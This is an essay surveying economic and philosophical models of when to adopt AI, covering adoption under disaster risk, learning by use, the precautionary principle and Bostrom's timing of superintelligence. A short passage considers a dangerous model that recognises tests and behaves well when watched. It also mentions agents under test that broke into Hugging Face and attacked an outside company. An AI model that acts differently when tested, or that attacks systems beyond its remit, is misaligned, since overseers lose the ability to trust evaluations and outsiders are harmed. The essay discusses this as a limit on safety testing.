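In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a new technology that could spread to every sector of the economy and improves faster than the old one. It may also lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a flood of disinformation that damages democracy. If that happens, some sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

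Under their assumptions, a sector should adopt the new technology when

α*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*) + (δ − α)*N*/(ρ − *h*)].

The symbols have these meanings, with values for one imaginary sector.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *O* and *N* | Quality of the old and the new technology | 1 and 1.2 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of new quality | 2 |
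| μ | Current belief that a disaster will come | 10% at first |
| λ | Yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 0.1 |
| η | Chance that the sector can't switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Discount rate | 5% |
| *g* and *h* | Yearly growth in quality, old and new | 1% and 3% |

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology for a year, here 0.2. The square brackets contain what the sector loses if a disaster comes and it is stuck with the new technology. It loses the old technology's output of 1 a year, which would have grown at 1% and is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25 today at a discount rate of 5%. The new technology produces 1.2 a year but does 2.4 of damage. This net loss of 1.2 a year grows at 3%, so its present value is 1.2/(0.05 − 0.03) = 60. The total loss is 85.

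The remaining term, μλη, is the yearly chance that all this happens. It starts at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the expected loss is 0.005 × 85 = 0.425 a year. Since that is more than twice the gain, the sector should wait.

People become more confident that a technology is safe while society waits, because a dangerous technology would eventually cause a disaster and each year without one is mild evidence of safety. With a disaster rate of 0.1, the odds that a disaster is coming start at 1 to 9 and fall by about 10% a year. Adoption is worthwhile once the probability of a disaster drops below 0.2/(0.05 × 85), or 4.7%, which takes 8.1 years if the quality gap between the two technologies stays constant.

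If the new technology improves faster, the sector should wait longer.

| Growth of the new technology | Loss if stuck | Belief at which adoption pays | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65 | 6.2% | 5.3 years |
| 3% | 85 | 4.7% | 8.1 years |
| 4% | 145 | 2.8% | 13.7 years |
| 4.5% | 265 | 1.5% | 19.8 years |

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth in a technology strengthens the case for waiting, even though it also makes the technology more useful. They assume that damage is proportional to what the technology can do, so faster growth makes a permanent disaster worse. Faster growth also moves more of the technology's value into the distant future, which a short delay barely affects. In the example, a year's delay gives up 0.2 whether growth is 3% or 4%. But safe use of the technology forever is worth 60 at 3% growth and 120 at 4%, so the share of that value lost to the delay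 is half as large in the faster case.

Holding the difference in quality fixed exaggerates the waits. If the new technology pulls ahead of the old one as these growth rates imply, the sector should adopt it after about four years at 3% growth and nearly seven at 4%. Faster growth still delays adoption here, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that it can bring adoption forward at first, because a technology that will soon be far better than the old one is worth some risk.

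Their illustration for the whole economy shows both effects. They assume 2% growth for the old technology, a 4% discount rate and a 20% initial chance of a disaster. A disaster would do damage worth five times output in the most vulnerable sectors and equal to output in the least vulnerable. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, the first sectors should adopt it after about 18 years and the last after about 40. At 3.8%, the first should adopt it after only nine years, but the last should wait almost 60.

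Firms would move faster than this because they don't bear all the damage. Suppose a firm in the imaginary sector would suffer only half of it. After a disaster, the firm's share of the damage would equal its output, so by being stuck it would lose only the 25 it could have earned with the old technology. Its expected loss is 0.005 × 25 = 0.125 a year, which is less than its gain of 0.2, so it adopts immediately. A tax of 0.3 a year, equal to the expected damage to everyone else, would make it wait.

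A single tax rate for all sectors may not be enough. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media companies, so the sectors where a technology does the most harm to others may also be the first to adopt it. Because a uniform tax would delay adoption in every sector without changing the order, they also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people have had more time to learn about it.

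The long waits depend heavily on the damage being permanent. If the sector in the example could escape after ten years, it would lose about 19 instead of 85 from being stuck. The expected loss would then be about 0.1 a year, and the sector should adopt at once, whether the new technology grows at 3% or 4%. The rule that faster growth calls for more caution also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Society would eventually want to use the technology there even after a disaster, so faster growth makes it more attractive.

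Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions should be interpreted with caution, rightly, because nobody knows the disaster rate for AI to within a factor of ten. But their model shows that a slow rollout can be right even for people who care only about average outcomes and think a disaster unlikely.

### Learning only through use

In that model, people learn at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of the harms that worry people. It is hard to find out in a laboratory what AI will do to jobs or to public debate.

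Gans analyses the opposite case, in which people learn only through use. In the first of two periods, a society chooses what share *x* of its economy will adopt the technology. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period. If the technology is harmful, it also does damage of 4. The chance that people discover the harm by the end of the first period is *x*, so full adoption always reveals it. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 0.9 times as much as those in the first.

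Suppose people think there is a 28% chance that the technology is harmful. One period of full adoption is then worth 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12 on average. If they could learn nothing, they should never adopt it.

If adoption is reversible, the chance to learn changes the answer to full adoption. Full adoption loses 0.12 in the first period but reveals whether the technology is safe. There is a 72% chance that it is safe and brings 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648 today. If it is harmful, the society withdraws it and loses nothing more. Full adoption is therefore worth 0.648 − 0.12 = 0.528. No partial adoption does better, because the value rises steadily with *x* once enough of the economy has adopted for people to learn anything useful.

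With benefit *b*, damage *d* and discount factor *v*, full reversible adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below (1 + *v*)*b*/(*d* + *vb*), which is 39% here. The 2024 draft has a minus sign instead of a plus in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61%. That limit can't be right, because full adoption is worth −0.55 at a 50% chance of harm.

If adoption is irreversible, the society can expand later but can't retreat. The plan is then worth

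−0.12*x* + 0.9 × (−0.12 + 0.84*x* − 0.84*x*²).

The first term is the expected loss in the first period. In the brackets, −0.12 + 0.84*x* is the value of moving to full adoption if no harm has appeared. The last term covers the case in which harm appears, which has a probability of 0.28*x* and leaves a share *x* of the economy losing 3 for another period.

The total is highest when about 42% of the economy adopts, but even then it is only 0.026, about a twentieth of the value of reversible adoption. Full adoption has a value of −0.228. The 42% recommendation is therefore fragile. If the chance of harm were 29% instead of 28%, the society should not adopt at all.

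Gans's draft misses this last point because it doesn't compare partial adoption with none. It recommends partial adoption up to a 33% chance of harm, but the true limit is about 28.6%. A society that followed the draft when the chance of harm was 30% would adopt in about a third of its economy and lose 0.067 on average.

| Chance of harm | If people can't learn | Reversible, learning by use | Irreversible, learning by use |
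|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

Learning by use makes people bolder about adopting reversible technologies. When the technology is irreversible, it makes optimists more cautious. At a 20% chance of harm, they adopt in 69% of the economy instead of all of it. It makes pessimists bolder only if the chance of harm is between 25% and 28.6%. In the version published in 2025, Gans concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and that reversibility strengthens the case. The corrected figures suggest that the case depends almost entirely on reversibility.

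Suppose the same society adopts nothing in the first period and runs laboratory tests instead. To be as good as the best plan for learning by use, the tests would have to catch 18% of harmful technologies if adoption is irreversible, and 84% if it is reversible. Someone who trusts laboratory tests only moderately should therefore wait for them before an irreversible choice and skip them before a reversible one.

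### Trying a little first

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to adoption, so a trial in a tenth of the economy has a 10% chance of revealing it. A careful trial of that size might detect harm much more often. If it revealed a harmful technology 60% of the time, the irreversible version of the plan would be worth about 0.29, eleven times as much as before. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms early enough to limit them.

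Some harms don't appear in small trials. A phone ban at one school reveals little about what would happen if every teenager in the country were offline. A firm that replaces its junior lawyers can hire experienced ones from its competitors, but this wouldn't work if every firm did the same. If harm showed up only after two thirds of the economy had adopted the technology, the society in the example would do best to adopt nothing, because the losses from learning about the harm would outweigh the benefit of knowing.

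In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a rule for when to run a trial. A regulator first chooses between releasing an AI system at once and testing it in a sandbox, which is a limited release under supervision. After the test, it either releases the system or withdraws it. They argue that a tax on expected harm can't achieve the same result, because developers who disagree about the risks would respond differently to the same tax, and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

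Companies face a milder form of the problem, since a system they install may become outdated. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices: deploy now, wait, or run a pilot that teaches the company how to use AI. In a simple two-year example, a system costs 16 to install and earns 10 in the first year. Once installed, it captures only a fifth of any later improvement in AI, whereas a company that installs next year gets all of it. A pilot costs 1, earns nothing, and makes the company 30% better at using AI the following year.

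| | Next year's AI is 1.5 times as good | Next year's AI is 2.5 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 5 | 7 |
| Wait | 0 | 9 |
| Pilot | 2.5 | 15.5 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but deployment goes from the most valuable choice to the least. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the paper presents a model with no data on actual companies. Still, the result doesn't depend on a disaster, so it gives firms a selfish reason to delay large commitments, which Acemoglu and Lensman don't consider. The result may also be weaker than it looks for AI agents, because companies can often upgrade them by switching to a newer model.

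### Which facts decide between the two models

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about whether people can discover a particular harm before a technology is in wide use, and whether they can still withdraw the technology afterwards. Given the same assumptions, they would all reach roughly the same conclusion.

Gans expects laboratory tests to work best when conditions outside the laboratory resemble those inside. Regulators already rely on such tests for drugs and building materials. Tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A language model may make pupils lazier in the first term but act as a patient private tutor over the following years, and a short trial would detect only the laziness. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

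CFCs show that learning from research can be hard to separate from learning from use. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland used chemistry to predict that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, eleven years before anyone reported the loss over Antarctica. But Rowland took up the question after hearing that another scientist, James Lovelock, had detected CFCs in the air far from any factory. They were there because people had been using them for forty years. If the world had decided in 1930 not to use CFCs, scientists would have had little reason to study how they might affect the ozone layer.

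In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, confidence that a technology is safe grows with each year without a disaster, but such a year is evidence of safety only if a danger could have come to light during it. If nobody is using or studying the technology, the belief should stay at 10% and the eight-year wait would never end.

Gans's argument fits some of AI's possible harms better than others. It fits the effect on employment fairly well, because that effect appears mainly through use and a government can respond with taxes, retraining or limits on particular uses. Help with making a pathogen is nearly the opposite case, because experts can test a model for it before release and a company can't retrieve the model's weights after publishing them. It makes sense to wait for those tests even if they are mediocre.

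Neither waiting nor a small trial deals well with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop needing them. This is a severe case of Collingridge's dilemma, because the loss would appear only after AI had taken over a large share of the work, and by then people might no longer have the power to reverse it.

Testing also becomes less informative if an AI system can recognise a test. Suppose a set of tests would expose a dangerous model 80% of the time, but the model recognises the tests half the time and behaves well when it does. The tests then catch it only 40% of the time. With the numbers in the last example, a 40% detection rate is still more than enough to justify waiting if release is irreversible, but far too low if it is reversible. Testing may also cause harm outside the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test,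 so people learned about the danger without releasing anything, but an outside company was still attacked.

Learning by use is worthless for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because the disaster itself would be the signal. Gans mostly considers more familiar harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman raised their initial chance of disaster to cover such harms as well, but they measure all damage in lost output, which is an awkward measure of extinction. Neither model separately counts the people who might die while a life-saving technology is delayed, though these deaths matter a great deal in Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence.

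These differences matter for proposals to pause. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, the case for a pause rests on what is learned during it, and without that learning only people who are very worried should want one. This is mostly right, but it leaves out preparation. Suppose the government in the first example learns nothing during a year's delay but uses the year to build defences that improve the bad outcome from −120 to −20. Adopting afterwards is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, against 22 for adopting now. A pause could therefore be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything about the danger, if people used it to develop better security, vaccines or a way to switch the system off.

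## Precaution and the cost of delay

Models of waiting need a probability of harm, but governments often have to decide before anyone can estimate one. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. They allow or require protective action before anyone has proved that a technology does harm. The rules vary widely in strength, so people who argue about the precautionary principle often have different rules in mind.

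### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify how likely the damage has to be or how much a government should spend on preventing it. Hardly anyone objects to this kind of precaution. Governments had already practised it in September 1987, when they signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs were causing the ozone loss over Antarctica.

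The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, is much stronger. It makes precaution a duty and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A company would have to show that a new chemical was safe, whereas under many older laws a regulator had to show that it was dangerous. Most countries already put this burden on the makers of new medicines.

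Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle but defends two narrower rules. Under his principle for irreversible harm, governments should give up something to keep their options open when they could not undo a loss, which is the reasoning behind quasi-option value. Under his principle for catastrophic harm, they should give special weight to the worst outcomes, even if those are unlikely or nobody can estimate their probability. In both cases, how much governments should give up depends on the size of the loss and the burden of preventing it. A government that followed these rules would take special precautions against AI that could help someone make a pathogen, but not against AI that drafts emails.

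### The paralysis objection

Sunstein objects mainly that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. A government that must avoid any step that might do serious harm cannot allow a new technology, and often cannot ban it either, because the ban might also do harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it in cold weather. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that more people died as a result than from the accident. Sunstein thinks people miss this problem because they look at only some of the risks, usually the new and frightening ones.

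Delay can also cause irreversible losses, whatever the reason for it, because people may die while they wait for a technology that could have saved them. Scientists genetically modified golden rice to supply vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills young children. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delay in approving the rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India alone over a decade. Other researchers reply that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties with good yields, so regulation probably caused only part of the delay.

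Defenders of precaution have tried to state the principle so that it doesn't forbid everything. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than that option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept. Suppose a new pesticide might raise a country's harvest by 2% or might ruin its soil for good, and nobody can estimate the odds. A well-fed country gives up little by refusing it. In a famine, people would care a great deal about the extra food, so the second condition fails and the argument no longer justifies refusing.

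Gardiner also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic. Without that limit, anyone could defeat the case for a precaution by imagining a disaster it might cause.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers the paralysis objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring governments to judge a precaution by the same rule as the danger it addresses. If the rule is to prevent anything with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe, a moderate carbon tax passes because nobody has described such a route for it, but an immediate worldwide ban on fossil fuels fails because it would leave farmers unable to grow or deliver enough food. Among the precautions that pass, Steel would choose the cheapest effective one.

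Together these replies answer the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, but what the principle implies for AI then depends on two disputed questions. Gardiner's conditions hold only if people can live contentedly without what superintelligence might bring. Steel's test permits a pause only if the pause itself could not plausibly lead to catastrophe.

### The case for a presumption in favour of innovation

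Some writers would put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies by default and governments step in once someone can show serious harm. Industry groups in Europe have campaigned for a similar "innovation principle".

This presumption has some support, because there are reasons to expect societies to be too cautious. Regulators may have to answer to a parliamentary committee for approving a dangerous drug, but seldom for delaying a good one, because the patients it would have saved don't know who they are. Inventors also have weaker incentives than would be best for society. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and most of the rest went to consumers. Approval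 requirements also compound. If a new product needs approval from ten bodies and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, only about 35% of products get through, even if all of them are harmless.

Thierer's presumption depends on people being able to correct mistakes afterwards, mostly through lawsuits, new rules and customers going elsewhere. A company with $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful, and no one could sue after human extinction. His argument is therefore strong for AI bookkeeping, which a firm can stop using, but weak for publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Sunstein's two rules cover roughly the cases where it is weak, so a government could apply both approaches to different decisions.

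### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the danger that superintelligence could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm, now disputes that this danger makes a clear case for precaution. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease, whereas critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. On this view, Gardiner's second condition fails because people have an enormous amount to gain.

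The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of dying at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years with it and 40 without it. Launching therefore gives them more expected years as long as *x* is below 97%.

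More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only twenty years and left quality of life unchanged, the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption about how long people would live.

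### How long to wait for safety research

Bostrom's second model adds the option of delaying launch while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has dropped to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk is already lower than that, it is best to launch at once.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
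|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch makes sense when safety research is either very slow or very fast. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 1% of its current level each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But one person in forty dies during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an even chance of saving each of them, so the delay lowers the average chance of survival by about 1.25 points, more than the research raises it. If research instead cuts the risk by 90% a year, waiting is worthwhile at first, but the risk falls to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so further delay soon brings little benefit. The longest waits are justified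 between these extremes, when research makes useful progress but needs many years to do so.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It spreads 40 years of life expectancy evenly, so that 2.5% of people die every year from the start. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. That share would rise slowly as today's population aged. If 1% died each year, the same formula would lengthen the table's eight-month wait to almost nine years and its 9.4-year wait to about seventeen. For anyone who thinks the risk is around 20%, this correction changes the recommended pause from a brief one to a long one.

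The results also depend on how people value their future years. Bostrom adds three refinements one after another, here with a starting risk of 50%.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years |
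| People are also averse to risk | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 8.4 years |

Discounting makes people more patient because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future and so count for little. A better life after the launch makes them less patient, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait if the risk is above 34%, even if life after the launch would be infinitely good. They can still have that life later, and waiting improves their chance of reaching it. When research reduces risk this quickly, the waits in the table all fall between about seven and eleven years, and even an infinitely good life after the launch would only shorten the wait to about three and a half. When research is slow, the recommendation ranges from launching now to waiting for a generation.

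The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low risk of dying that the model assumes superintelligence would bring, so a year's delay barely reduces their life expectancy. Someone of 80 has about a 5% chance of dying within the year and should want a much earlier launch. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have most to gain from speed, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner. He also considers the view that people have had a full life by about seventy and gain little from living longer, which would favour the young and a later launch. He thinks this view rests on a confusion between age and the poor health that usually comes with it.

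### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a system can do the full range of human work, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk then falls in four stages, at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

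If the risk is 50% when the system is ready, the first two stages lower it to about 26% in 1.3 years. If the third stage would cut the remaining risk by 5% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch before that stage begins. Waiting another five years would lower the risk only to 20%, and too many people would die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 80%, waiting through the third stage is also justified, for a total of 6.3 years.

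Reaching the system sooner can even be worthwhile, because the most productive research comes after it exists. Suppose the system is five years away, an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and research in the meantime reduces that risk by 5% a year. If people could skip those five years, the best choice in the model would be to do so, then pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On the slower path, they would launch five years later at a risk of 20%, so in the model the five years gained are worth six more percentage points of extinction risk.

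The phrase sounds more cautious than the numbers, which depend on the windfall. It seems plausible that researchers learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, and Amodei makes a similar point about today's models and those of 2023. But the rate of 70% a year is an assumption, and researchers could learn much less in the first months if the system recognises tests. The pause also comes when the system is most valuable and rivals are closest behind. Someone who doubts that companies or governments would stop at that point has a reason to want slower development before then.

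In another model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it as they improve it. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In a second scenario, they lengthen it from 3.9 years to just over five, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

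### How a pause could go wrong

In the models, a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom warns that in practice, a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. If governments exempt national security, the work may move into secret military projects. Companies might keep improving chips and algorithms during a ban on training, causing AI to advance abruptly when the ban ends. An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could become a tyranny, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

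Some of these dangers meet Steel's test, because a pause could plausibly lead to catastrophe through tyranny or a sudden leap in capability. But they don't all apply to every pause. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that several items on the list describe a pause that fails, for example because work continues elsewhere, and that a successful pause would also stop progress on algorithms. The objection is fair as a point about how to design a pause, but governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed.

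Bostrom compares three kinds of pause in AI development. If a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, there is little risk of bureaucracy, militarisation or permanence, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is only a few months long, which may be too short. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more of these risks. An international ban could avoid a rush into military projects if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the hardest to end, because no country would still be developing AI. He also sees room for a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

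### Who counts, and who decides

All of these results rest on a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of people who already exist count. On an impersonal view, future generations count too, even though their existence depends on what people do now. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work. The choice of view matters greatly because extinction would also prevent every later generation from living. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, he took an impersonal view and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

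Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the recommendations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A reader in the paper's discussion recalculated its second model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait eleven years before launch instead of eight months. This would lower their life expectancy from about 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to 6%. The same reader found that one of the paper's tables gives the wrong wait for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, which should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3.

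Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. Bostrom can reply that he only worked out where one moral view leads, but Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the analysis from the other view for a future that may never come. Häggström argues that the models count people's well-being but largely ignore what they want. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life at even a 1% risk of killing everyone. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

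Bostrom has answered similar criticism in the LessWrong discussion. He would not call the person-affecting view correct, but he thinks it deserves consideration alongside others, and that philosophers can usefully work out what a view implies without endorsing it. He adds that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. In the paper, he does consider that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and that younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He also says that an analysis can inform a choice regardless of who should make it.

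That last reply justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. A surgeon who has explained the odds still needs the patient's agreement. Here a few companies would impose the risk on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it. The surgery analogy also leaves out future generations, who might never exist if the transition fails, whereas a patient's children survive a failed operation.

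Another critic in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion noted that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simplest model shows only that life expectancy rises and ignores how the years are distributed. He also thinks killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

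Several readers thought the models left out important outcomes. A few powerful people might use superintelligence to hold everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death, or might keep the life-extending treatments for themselves. Doctors might also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a much longer wait. He models a sudden drop in mortality but doesn't estimate how likely it is. He told readers he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. In November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), he called an estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound".

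On the impersonal view, each of the vast number of people who might one day exist counts as much as someone alive now, so the interests of everyone alive count for almost nothing by comparison. One of Bostrom's defenders on LessWrong called this a ghastly moral position. The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also attacks the idea that risks to human existence carry extraordinary moral weight, which it traces to *Astronomical Waste*. People can also take a position between these extremes. When the reader redid the calculation with only a modest weight for future generations, the wait still grew by a decade.

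### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University asks how long people should use AI if it makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year they use it. He assumes they can stop at any time and keep what they have gained.

The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption, so welfare starts at 6. Suppose first that every 10% rise in consumption adds the same 0.1 to welfare, however rich people already are, which economists call a risk aversion of 1. Running the AI for another year then adds 0.1 to welfare but carries a 1% risk of extinction, which would lose all of it. This is worthwhile until welfare reaches 10, when the expected loss equals the gain.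 That takes 40 years, by which time people are about 55 times as rich and have run a one in three risk of extinction.

With a risk aversion of 2, extra income loses its value much faster. Welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, so welfare is 6 today and can't exceed 7 however rich people become. People should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at either level of risk aversion, because a year's expected loss would be 0.12 (2% of 6) and its gain at most 0.1. Economists' estimates of risk aversion commonly range from about 1 to 3, so it is unclear from the data which answer is right.

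Jones also considers AI that saves lives, which greatly raises the risk people should accept. A tenth decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as each of the others, whereas a tenth car is worth far less than the first. If AI doubled life expectancy and people valued all years equally, the argument that gives Bostrom a maximum acceptable risk of 97% would give 50%, however little people cared about money. Jones and Bostrom differ mostly because Jones starts from wealth and Bostrom starts from extra years of life.

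Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell view speed more favourably in *Existential Risk and Growth*, even though they care about the whole future of humanity. They assume that some levels of technology are dangerous to remain at, such as having nuclear weapons but poor safeguards. Faster growth gets people through those levels sooner. It also makes them richer, and a rich society will spend more on safety because it gains little from further consumption. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls.

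Suppose people face a 1% risk of extinction each year until they reach a safe level of technology, which takes 100 years. They have a 37% chance of getting there. If they progress twice as fast, they need only 50 years and the chance rises to 61%. If the faster pace also raises the yearly risk to 1.5%, the chance is 47%, which is still better than at the slower pace. If it raises the yearly risk to 2.5%, the chance is 28%, which is worse.

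This argument works for dangers that last as long as people stay at a given level of technology, but not for dangers that come with each new step. If people have to make 100 risky inventions, each with a 1% chance of destroying humanity, their chance of survival is 37% at any speed, and less if hurrying makes them careless. Launching superintelligence is mostly a danger of the second kind. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are mostly of the first, so someone who fears them more than AI has a better reason to want speed. The argument also assumes that rich societies will spend their money on safety, which AI companies racing one another may not do.

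### One delay under four standards

The same facts can support opposite choices, depending on what people value. Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and ten years of research would lower it to 5%. A successful launch would make people 55 times richer. The first row below also assumes that a successful launch would let people live for another 1,400 years and that 1% of people die each year until the launch. The second and third rows leave out longer lives and add up welfare on Jones's scale over 40 years.

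| What counts | Launch now | Wait ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today | 1,260 | 1,213 | Launch |
| Their wealth, with a risk aversion of 1 | 360 | 345 | Launch |
| Their wealth, with a risk aversion of 2 | 251 | 259 | Wait |
| The chance that humanity survives the launch | 90% | 95% | Wait |

Someone who wants to live for centuries and someone who wants humanity to last can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about a pause. They have less reason to disagree if research lowers the risk faster. If ten years of research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, waiting is better by all four standards, although launching would still be better by the first standard if 2.5% of people died each year, as in Bostrom's model.

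## Steps that keep options open

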